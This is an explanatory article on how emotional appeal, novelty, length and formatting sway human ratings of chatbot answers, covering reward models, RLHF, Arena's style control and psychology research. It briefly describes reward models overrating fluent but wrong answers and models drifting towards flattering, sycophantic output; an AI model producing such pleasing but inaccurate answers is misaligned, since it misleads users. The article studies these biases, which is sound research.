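# Emotional appeal and novelty as hidden influences on human ratings of language model answers

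## What are human preference data, and what would count as a confound in them?

Human preference data show which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person preferred, or what score the person gave each answer. Developers use them to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to rank finished models. A rater is anyone whose judgment is recorded, whether a paid annotator, a volunteer on a public voting site, or a user who presses the thumbs-up button under a reply.

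Human preference data exist because nobody knows how to write down what makes an answer good. A programmer can write code to check a sum, but not to check whether advice about a quarrel with a neighbour is sound. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats human judgments as a proxy for this missing standard, and notes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. The proxy can go wrong because a rater may pick an answer for being funny, alarming or unexpected, and the recorded choice looks the same as if the rater had checked the facts.

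### From a vote to a trained model

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot why leaves change colour in autumn. The chatbot could explain plainly that the green pigment breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer, while many trees make their red pigment in autumn. Or it could express delight at the question, compare the tree to a hotel guest packing in a hurry, and say that all the colours were there from the start. The second answer is more fun to read, but it is wrong about the red pigment.

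On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor types a question and sees two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's voters, the visitor may continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and learns the models' names only after voting. The result is a prompt, two answers and a label, which is how Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) define a preference dataset in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice or show that the chosen answer is correct. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

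To get from votes to scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

where P is the probability that a rater prefers A, and exp(a) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 0.5 gives the leader 62%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

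*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models. Each model gets one score, and the models are ranked by the set of scores that best fits the votes. Training a language model requires a score for each answer to each prompt, which comes from a separate neural network called a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. For every recorded comparison, training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P(chosen beats rejected), where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The adjustment is large if the reward model scored the rejected answer much higher, and very small if it already scored the chosen answer much higher. After many thousands of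 comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

A reward model can predict raters' choices very well without being reliable on facts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that reward models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the gap between two answers' scores matched the share of raters who chose the higher-scoring one. Yet on a question about American presidential elections, their reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent, detailed answer containing subtle errors than to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. People had written both answers, and the reward model had been trained only on text from language models, which may explain part of the failure.

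The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, the language model would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off:

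p′(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here p(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a given prompt, p′(y) is the probability after ideal training, and r(y) is the reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z, which is the same for every answer to that prompt, makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

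If the starting model is equally likely to write the plain answer about leaves and the lively one, and the reward model scores the lively one 0.3 higher, which corresponds to 57% of votes, then at β = 1 the trained model would write the lively answer 1.35 times as often as the plain one, the same ratio as in the votes. At β = 0.1 it would write it about 20 times as often. Real training only approximates this solution, but a modest majority among raters can become something close to a fixed habit in the model. The method that Rafailov and colleagues propose skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, but it aims at the same solution, so whatever swayed the raters still influences the model.

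### When a feature is a confound

A confound in human preference data is a feature of an answer that sways ratings and that people mistake for the quality they wanted to measure. Length is a familiar example, because raters often favour longer answers. Whether a feature is a confound depends on what the ratings are for. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *HelpSteer* that creativity and humour can improve a story, add nothing to text classification, and may harm formal business writing. If a user asks for a joke, humour is part of the answer's quality and not a confound.

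In the autumn leaves example, suppose the plain answer leads by 0.5 on quality, mainly because it is right about the reds, and the lively answer gains 0.8 from its tone. If the two effects add up, the plain answer ends 0.3 behind, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it 1 / (1 + exp(0.3)), or about 43% of the votes. If both answers had the same tone, it would get about 62% of them.

People often confuse the claim that raters like a lively tone with the stronger claim that they like it at the expense of accuracy. The first claim is about answers that are otherwise alike, and it holds in this example because the lively answer would take 69% of the votes against an equally accurate plain one. The second claim requires the tone to outweigh a real difference in correctness. If the tone were worth 0.3 instead of 0.8, raters would still like it and it would draw some votes away from the accurate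 answer, but the accurate answer would win with 55%.

Vote counts cannot establish that liking the tone is an error. A reader who finishes the lively answer but would have given up on the plain one may learn more about leaves despite the slip. A student who copies the slip into an exam is worse off. Calling the preference a mistake requires a standard from outside the votes, such as the instructions the raters were following or what they would say on reflection.

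The share of votes an answer wins doesn't show how much of the result came from quality and how much from tone. An answer that led by 0.5 on quality but trailed by 0.8 on tone would get 43% of the votes, and so would one that was 0.3 worse on quality when tone made no difference, because the formula uses only the total. Reward models have the same limitation. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert's companion lecture, describes them as compressing helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and more into a single number.

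Movva and colleagues caution that the features they link to raters' choices may not have caused those choices, but that a model can learn them anyway. For example, if the livelier answers in a dataset were also better researched, a reward model might learn to reward liveliness even though every rater chose answers for their research.

### Emotional salience and novelty

Emotional salience is the degree to which an answer draws attention by arousing feeling, whether through enthusiasm, warmth, humour, outrage or alarm. Psychologists commonly describe feelings by their valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, from calm to excited. Enthusiasm is pleasant and excited, warmth is pleasant and usually calm, outrage and alarm are unpleasant and excited, and gloom is unpleasant and calm.

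Software that rates "sentiment" from negative to positive measures only valence. It would put an outraged answer next to a gloomy one and far from an enthusiastic one, even if outrage and enthusiasm hold a reader's attention for the same reason. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines sentiment bias as a difference in judgment caused by emotional tone rather than factual correctness. The definition was written for AI judges, which are language models that stand in for human raters, but it applies equally well to people if "tone" covers both valence and arousal.

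Novelty is the degree to which an answer departs from what the reader expected, and it can lie in the wording or in the ideas. The hotel guest packing in a hurry is new wording for an old explanation. A plainly worded answer suggesting that red pigment may work as a sunscreen for the leaf would give most readers a new idea. Typicality is the opposite of novelty in wording. Researchers usually measure it as the probability that a base language model, which has learned only to continue text, assigns to the answer. Novelty in ideas is harder to measure this way, and a botanist may already know an idea that would surprise a schoolchild.

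Raters can reward novelty only when they are shown novel answers. Movva and colleagues separate a dataset's measurable preferences, the features on which the paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer wins. People may like many things that a dataset can't measure. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and looked at the answers in sets of four, the most that raters usually see at once. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, although plenty of the people they surveyed preferred such answers. So when the ratings in a dataset show no preference for unusual ideas, the reason may be that the answers contained hardly any.

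### Who judged what, and under which instructions

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from six datasets. The collectors of each told raters to look for different things, so what would count as a confound differs too.

The Reddit data consist of pairs of comments from the discussion site, and the comment with more upvotes counts as preferred. Voters received no instructions and were never asked to compare the two comments. Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Because people wrote these comments, not language models, preferences found in the data may not carry over to chatbot answers.

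Arena's votes come from volunteers who bring their own prompts and apply their own standards. Chiang and colleagues chose simple comparisons over absolute scores because it would be difficult to set a consistent grading rubric for so many people. By April 2025 the site had collected more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The French government runs a similar service, and Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that rankings from such votes depend on who chooses to take part and what they ask.

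For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 models. Some of the conversations were about the participants' values or a controversial subject. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good. They also told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not confound the ratings.

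For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to write sets of four answers that differed in the values they expressed, then paid 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the answer they preferred from such sets. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons, and annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of them.

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues asked American crowdworkers to pick the more helpful and honest of two answers or, in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them interpret helpfulness for themselves, and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with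 50% by chance.

HelpSteer, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has the strictest instructions of the six. About 200 American annotators passed a training course and a test, then scored each answer separately, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues gave them written criteria for every score; full marks for correctness, for instance, required an answer with no false or misleading information. A successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), used about 1,000 annotators, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct comparisons with written reasons. Style came up in 5.9% of those reasons, and factors related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, in 1.4%. The paper interprets this as evidence that its guidance to focus on substance worked. That may be so, but annotators write down only the reasons they notice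 and think worth mentioning, and a cheerful tone could influence their choice without appearing among them.

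## Why might raters reward what moves or surprises them?

Raters can notice an answer's tone faster than they can check its facts. A rater can tell within a sentence that an answer about autumn leaves is cheerful, but has to know some botany or look it up to find out whether the answer is right about the red pigment. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes feelings of goodness or badness as rapid and automatic, and notes how quickly the word "treasure" produces such a feeling.

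Most of the psychology in this section comes from research on lectures, textbooks, hazards and rumours, much of it decades older than chatbots. It offers predictions about how people rate model answers, and some of these conflict.

### How much of an answer do raters read?

The most direct evidence on how raters spend their effort comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 300 people judged 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three people judging each pair. Raters had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal it, so the mouse's path gave an estimate of where each rater was looking and for how long.

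Raters often decided before they had finished reading, although the instructions asked them to read both answers carefully. They seldom skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more as they went on, especially in the answer they later rejected. In about half of the trials they reread something, most often in the answer they chose.

Raters who read less of the text did not disagree with each other more. This is only mildly reassuring, because two raters who both stop early can agree on an answer and both miss a mistake in its last paragraph. If raters do stop early, features visible in the first lines, including tone, should affect ratings more than errors further down. This difference should be larger when answers are long or the subject is unfamiliar. De Langis and colleagues did not test this because they had no separate measure of which answers were correct.

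### Liking as a shortcut

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people often judge a thing by how they feel about it, which is easier than weighing its pros and cons. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic. Risk and benefit tend to go together in the world, because societies ban things that are both dangerous and useless, yet people tend to see them as opposites. Someone who thinks X-rays very useful, for example, also tends to think them safe. The affect heuristic would explain this, because one good or bad feeling could be producing both judgments.

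Deliberate reasoning could produce the same pattern if people asked about risk reported the risk minus the benefit. To separate the two explanations, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and eating beef, and gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. Time pressure leaves less room for reasoning, so a stronger pattern in the hurried group would point to feeling. The average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other, where −1 would mean perfect opposition and 0 no relation. The evidence is not overwhelming, because when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of only borderline statistical significance.

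In a second experiment, they told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and found that this changed judgments of both. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment and largely confirmed the result, although telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. If the affect heuristic also applies to chatbot answers, a rater who likes an answer will think it more accurate and less harmful, especially when the rater is in a hurry.

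The halo effect is a similar spillover, in which a judgment of one quality affects judgments of others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that army officers gave the same soldier suspiciously similar marks for physique, intelligence and leadership. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as more appealing, and generally denied that liking him had affected those ratings.

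If ratings of chatbots work the same way, tone would still affect the correctness score on a form that scores correctness and coherence separately, like HelpSteer's. Raters' written reasons would not reveal the influence either, if raters are as unaware of it as those students were.

### The Dr. Fox lectures

In the early 1970s Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and other professionals as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on mathematics and human behaviour. The actor knew nothing about his subject, game theory in the education of physicians. He spoke confidently for an hour in double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, then took questions. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that he gave the talk three times to a total of 55 people, and that none of them realised it was nonsense.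 In the questionnaire results quoted by the magazine Significance, every listener said he had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said he had presented his material in a well-organised way.

The original study is weak evidence. In a review of student ratings, the educational psychologist Marsh lists its faults, including a poor questionnaire and a topic unfamiliar to the audience. Most importantly, it had no control group, so nobody can say how the same audience would have rated a dull lecture or a sound one.

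Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, supplied the comparison. They filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, which covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points. He delivered each version once with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, and once without. They randomly assigned groups of students to the lectures, and 207 students rated the one they saw and took a 26-question test. The average results were:

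| Teaching points | Rating, lively | Rating, flat | Test score, lively | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Students clearly liked the lively delivery, but it is less clear that they valued it over substance. The lively lecture with 4 points got a higher average rating than the flat lecture with 26, but the difference was not statistically significant, and students who saw these two lectures did equally well on the test. Students may also have had good reason to like the lively delivery, since they scored higher after a lively lecture than after a flat one with the same content. Ware and Williams caution that the lively lecturer may have taught them more or may only have made them try harder on the test.

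A lively manner may also hide differences in content. With flat delivery, covering 26 points instead of 4 raised the average rating by 14.3. With lively delivery it raised the rating by only 4.1, which was not statistically significant, although test scores still rose by 3. In the earlier example of the two answers about leaves, tone only added to or subtracted from an answer's lead on quality. If tone also makes raters less sensitive to quality, a better answer has a smaller advantage when both answers are lively. This second effect is probably small. Marsh reports that a meta-analysis of the Dr. Fox experiments by Abrami, Leventhal and Perry found that such interactions explained no more than 5% of the variation in ratings. The same analysis found that expressiveness had a substantial effect on ratings and a small one on learning, while the reverse was true of content.

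Raters' motivation also affects how much they reward a lively manner. *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales* (Marsh and Ware, 1981) reanalysed two of the experiments and split the ratings into five factors. When students had an incentive to learn, a lively manner raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, which is what an accurate observer would report. When they had no incentive, it affected all five factors more than content did, much as would be expected from a halo effect. A user with a real question resembles the motivated students, while a paid annotator judging an answer to somebody else's question may have less reason to care about its content.

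Marsh suggests that thin content also escaped notice because students who had seen only one 20-minute lecture couldn't know that four teaching points were few. Marsh predicted that they would judge content more accurately if they saw both a full lecture and a thin one. Preference data usually come from comparing answers, so the Dr. Fox effect may be weaker there than in the original experiments. But comparisons expose missing information better than false information, since a rater who reads two conflicting explanations of red leaves learns that one must be wrong but not which one.

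Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new groups of students and again obtained high ratings. This time they also asked the students directly what they had learned. The students had enjoyed the lecture but did not believe it had taught them anything. This suggests that people asked a general question about quality may reward entertainment, even if they would be more discerning when asked something narrower, such as what they learned.

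### Seductive details

Textbook writers often add striking but irrelevant facts to keep readers interested. Education researchers have called these "seductive details" since the late 1980s. In experiments that Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer published in 1998, students read an explanation of how lightning forms. Some versions included asides, such as a story about lightning tearing a hole in a football player's helmet. Students who read the asides remembered fewer of the main ideas and solved fewer problems about lightning. A 2020 meta-analysis by NarayanKripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope found an average learning loss of about a third of a standard deviation, though results varied considerably between studies.

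Unlike a lively manner, seductive details draw the reader's attention away from the explanation. An answer with a good anecdote could therefore win a vote for being interesting but leave the reader understanding less. The lightning experiments measured learning, though, not which version readers preferred.

The evidence on a lively manner is more mixed. Wang (2022), in *To Be Expressive or Not*, found that 78 students did better in the long term with video lectures from a teacher with exaggerated facial expressions than with an ordinary teacher or an audio recording. By contrast, *Instructors’ expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners’ prior knowledge is low* reports that such behavior hindered beginners' learning. A livelier answer might therefore help one rater and distract another, even if both vote for it.

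### False news and the lure of surprise

The largest study of novelty and emotion, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), followed about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter, each spreading a story that fact-checkers had judged true, false or mixed. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that first posted them.

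To test whether novelty was responsible, they sampled tweets that about 5,000 users could have seen in the 60 days before passing on these stories. Software sorted the words in the tweets into 200 topics. A story counted as more novel the further its mix of topics was from the mix in those earlier tweets. False stories were more novel than true ones on all three measures of distance. Replies to false stories also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true stories contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

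Vosoughi and colleagues say they cannot claim that novelty caused the retweets. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) analysed the same data in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*. They found that the false rumours that spread furthest were those with more words of trust, anticipation and anger, and with more positive language overall, rather than those with the most surprise or disgust in their replies. False rumours may surprise people more on average even if surprise is not what makes a particular rumour spread.

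Researchers also disagree about how true and false news spread. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier, smaller Facebook study found more shares per rumour for true rumours than for false ones. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) concludes that true and false news may spread in much the same way, except that one is more infectious. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) adds that researchers usually have to guess who passed a story to whom, and that their assumptions affect which users look influential. These criticisms concern the shape of the retweet chains more than the finding that people shared false stories more readily.

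Even that finding applies only loosely to ratings of chatbot answers. People retweet things to amuse their friends, to warn them or to mock whoever wrote them, and they don't have to judge quality as a rater does. The study makes it plausible that an unexpected claim will hold a rater's attention, but not that the rater will prefer the answer containing it.

In an example from De Langis and colleagues, surprise may have both drawn a rater's attention and influenced the rater's choice. A user had asked for interesting flavourings to mix with beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other suggested mayonnaise and mustard, then went off topic, adding that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon". The rater's attention, as estimated from mouse activity, was concentrated on that odd phrase, and the rater chose the answer that contained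 it.

The recording shows where the rater lingered but not why. The rater may have found the mayonnaise claim funny, or just hard to understand. The rater may also have lingered on it but preferred the answer for another reason, such as its offer of more recipes. Raters tended to go back to the answer they were about to choose, so the attention may have followed the decision. Afterwards, raters picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. An amused rater would have had to pick "other" or call the answer helpful. To find out whether the mayonnaise claim led the rater to choose the answer, researchers would have to show other raters the same answer without it.

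### Reasons to expect the opposite

Several well-known findings suggest that people like what is familiar. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some once and others as many as 25 times. People guessed more favourable meanings for the words and characters they had seen more often, and they liked the more familiar faces better. Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect. It predicts that raters who use chatbots every day will come to prefer the phrases and layouts that chatbots usually produce. However, Matthew Montoya and colleagues found in a 2017 meta-analysis that liking eventually falls as exposures accumulate.

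Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, is one explanation of mere exposure. Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued in 2004 that people enjoy fluent processing and attribute the pleasure to the thing itself. Fluency can also affect judgments of truth. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were more likely to call statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text colour made them easy to read. If raters respond in the same way, they should prefer plain, predictable wording and be less likely to notice errors in it. This would fit the preference for typical text that researchers have measured in human ratings.

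Armstrong found an exception when he rewrote the conclusions of four management papers to make them easier or harder to read without changing their content. He asked 32 business school academics to rate the competence of the research, and they gave the easiest versions the lowest marks. In the two cases with three versions, the moderately difficult one scored highest. The sample was small, but the results suggest that experts sometimes take difficulty as a sign of serious work.

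Around 1970, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty and complexity raise arousal, and that people enjoy a moderate amount of arousal more than very little or a great deal. A graph of liking against novelty would then look like an upside-down U. Berlyne's theory could reconcile the other findings, because people would welcome more novelty when they are bored and less when they are confused. It is also hard to refute, since a steady rise or fall in liking could be one side of the curve. Colin Martindale and colleagues reported in 1990 that they often did not find this curve in their experiments, and that meaningfulness predicted liking better than complexity did.

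Some of the conflict disappears if novelty of wording and novelty of ideas have different effects. Fluency mainly concerns wording, whereas the Twitter study measured unfamiliar topics. Raters might therefore like a surprising idea best in familiar words, as in the plainly worded sunscreen explanation of red leaves. The mechanisms also apply to different kinds of task:

| Mechanism | Prediction about ratings | Where it should hold |
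|---|---|---|
| Effort | Tone outweighs errors that take work to find | Long or technical answers |
| Affect heuristic | Raters think answers they like are more accurate and less harmful | Quick judgments, advice about risks |
| Halo effect | Warmth raises scores for unrelated qualities | Forms with a separate score for each quality |
| Dr. Fox effect | A lively manner makes up for thin content | Answers rated singly by people with no need to learn |
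| Seductive details | Striking asides win votes but reduce understanding | Explanations and teaching |
| Surprise | Unexpected claims hold attention and may win votes | News, trivia and open questions |
| Mere exposure | Familiar phrases and layouts win | Routine requests from frequent users |
| Processing fluency | Answers that are easy to read win and seem truer | Factual questions that raters cannot check |
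| Inverted U | Moderate novelty beats both the dull and the bizarre | Stories, jokes and brainstorming |

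## How are hidden influences on ratings measured, and what did length and formatting show?

Researchers usually measure a hidden influence by testing whether a feature of an answer predicts votes after controlling for other differences between the answers. Length and formatting are the easiest features to study because a computer can count words, headings and bullet points. Tone and novelty are harder to score, but researchers study them with much the same methods and can make the same mistakes.

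*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, shows why allowing for other differences matters. It analysed comparisons that OpenAI had collected by asking people which of two summaries of a text was better. It treated each feature of a summary as a player in a tournament. If a long, fluent summary beat a short one containing an invented fact, "long" and "fluent" each scored a win over "short" and "invented fact". Features shared by both summaries cancelled out. The Bradley-Terry formula then used these wins and losses to estimate each feature's strength. The features raters favoured most varied with the task and the kind of text, but raters fairly consistently disliked summaries that were too brief, strayed from the main point or contained invented facts.

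The weakness of this method is that it gives every feature of a winning summary full credit for the win. If long summaries also tend to be more complete, length gets credit for wins that were due to completeness. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A regression can divide the credit because it estimates the influence of several features at once.

### Style control on Arena

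In August 2024, many users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high on Arena and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. LMSYS, the research group then running Arena, suspected that voters were partly rewarding presentation, and introduced style control in *Does style matter?* to estimate how much.

The method starts by counting four things in each answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold. The last three are elements of Markdown, a simple code that chat websites turn into formatted text. For each feature, LMSYS then calculated the relative difference between the two answers:

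(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 20/60, or 0.33. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, and the same gap of 20 tokens gives only 0.02. LMSYS next put the four differences on a common scale, so that their effects could be compared, and added them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

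P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Here a and b are the scores of the two models, z₁ to z₄ are the scaled differences in style, and g₁ to g₄ are the style coefficients. A computer finds the scores and coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. Each model's new score estimates how it would do against rivals whose answers had the same length and formatting as its own.

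The coefficient for length was 0.249. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would get 56% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer from an equally strong model. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, so an answer with one standard deviation more of any of them would get less than 51%.

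Even these modest effects changed the rankings, because many models had nearly the same score. Before the correction, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared sixth place:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
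| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. The same model held first place in both rankings, so style explained some models' positions much better than others'.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The text ranking appears to use style control by default, since Arena treats search as an exception in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, without style control, the default for search again after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

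Arena uses the same technique for influences other than style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from conversations that had started with a single model and then turned into comparisons. Arena found that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added a term to the regression for each bias.

### How a tone effect can shrink

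The same regression can show whether an apparent preference for a cheerful tone is really a preference for longer answers. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 comparisons between a cheerful answer and a neutral one, written by equally strong models. In these comparisons, the cheerful answer is usually longer, and the two answers always differ in length by the same amount.

| Comparisons | Number | Votes for the cheerful answer | Share |
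|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful answer is longer | 800 | 585 | 73% |
| Cheerful answer is shorter | 200 | 71 | 36% |
| All | 1,000 | 656 | 66% |

If the researchers look only at tone, they find that cheerful answers win 66% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.65 in the Bradley-Terry formula. To separate tone from length, they can treat the first two rows as two equations. A share of 73% corresponds to a lead of 1.0, and 36% to a deficit of 0.6, so

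tone + length = 1.0
tone − length = −0.6

Adding the equations gives 0.2 for tone, which leaves 0.8 for length. Between two answers of equal length, the cheerful one would win 55% of the votes instead of 66%, so most of the apparent preference for cheerfulness was a preference for longer answers.

The calculation depends on the 200 comparisons in which the cheerful answer was shorter. If cheerful answers had always been longer, no amount of data of this kind could have separated the effects of tone and length. The 0.2 is also not always the right number, because a cheerful writer may add a greeting and an offer of further help, which makes some of the extra length part of the tone. Someone who wants to know what happens when a model becomes more cheerful in its usual way may care more about the 0.65, provided that the tone caused all the extra length.

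The Arena data showed a similar pattern. When LMSYS controlled for Markdown alone, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length to the regression reduced it to 0.031. Adding Markdown to a regression that already included length lowered the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore associated with the length of the answers containing them.

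### Length and formatting in other data

Style control had a precedent in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model compares answers in place of human raters. Developers could raise a model's score on the original version by making its answers longer. The length-controlled version estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. According to LMSYS, it scales the difference in length d as tanh(d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of such differences and tanh levels off at 1 and −1. A lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of three as 0.995, so extra words hardly change the correction once the lead is large. Unlike Arena's formula, this one treats a difference between 20 and 40 tokens the same as one between 500 and 520.

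The preference for length has also appeared outside Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from votes in the company's chat application, which sometimes asks users mid-conversation to compare their current model's answer with a rival's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the rival's won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw figures may partly reflect which models write long answers, but Scale AI still found a preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers in a regression that gave each model its own score. Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth.

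Scale AI's regression also suggested that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI proposes that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor may be responsible. Prompt difficulty could be that factor. In Scale AI's data, versions of Claude that reason at length before answering beat the ordinary versions mainly on difficult prompts, where they probably also take the longest. Slow answers would then win more often even if users had no preference for waiting.

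The most detailed analysis of Arena votes is an economics paper, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), which treated answers as products and votes as purchases. Caoui fitted a demand model to 85,257 votes on English conversations from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. Economists use such models to work out what buyers value in a product such as a car. In this model, an answer's appeal to a voter depends on its length, formatting, readability and tone, and on the average appeal of the language model that wrote it. A vote of "both are bad" means that neither answer met the voter's minimum standard.

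The model's main advantage over style control is that it lets tastes differ between voters and between prompts. When the model used the same taste for everybody, the coefficient for length was 0.086, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer (roughly 1,200 tokens) would win 52% of decisive votes against an otherwise equal answer. When tastes could vary, the average coefficient was 0.694, and the longer answer would win 67% of decisive votes from a voter with average taste. The coefficient for positive tone fell from 0.19 to 0.05 once tastes could depend on the prompt.

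Caoui also estimated how much a model's appeal to voters rises with its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. An extra 1,200 tokens added about as much appeal as 20 points on a 0-to-100 index combining those scores. Voters' estimated tastes for length vary so widely that, if they follow the bell curve the model assumes, about a quarter of voters would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers to a typical prompt.

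Formatting also affected ratings, and its effect depended on the request. Tables helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance, but did little for writing tasks and sometimes made answers less popular. Any method that uses one coefficient for all prompts will therefore correct too little where voters care a lot about tables and too much where they don't.

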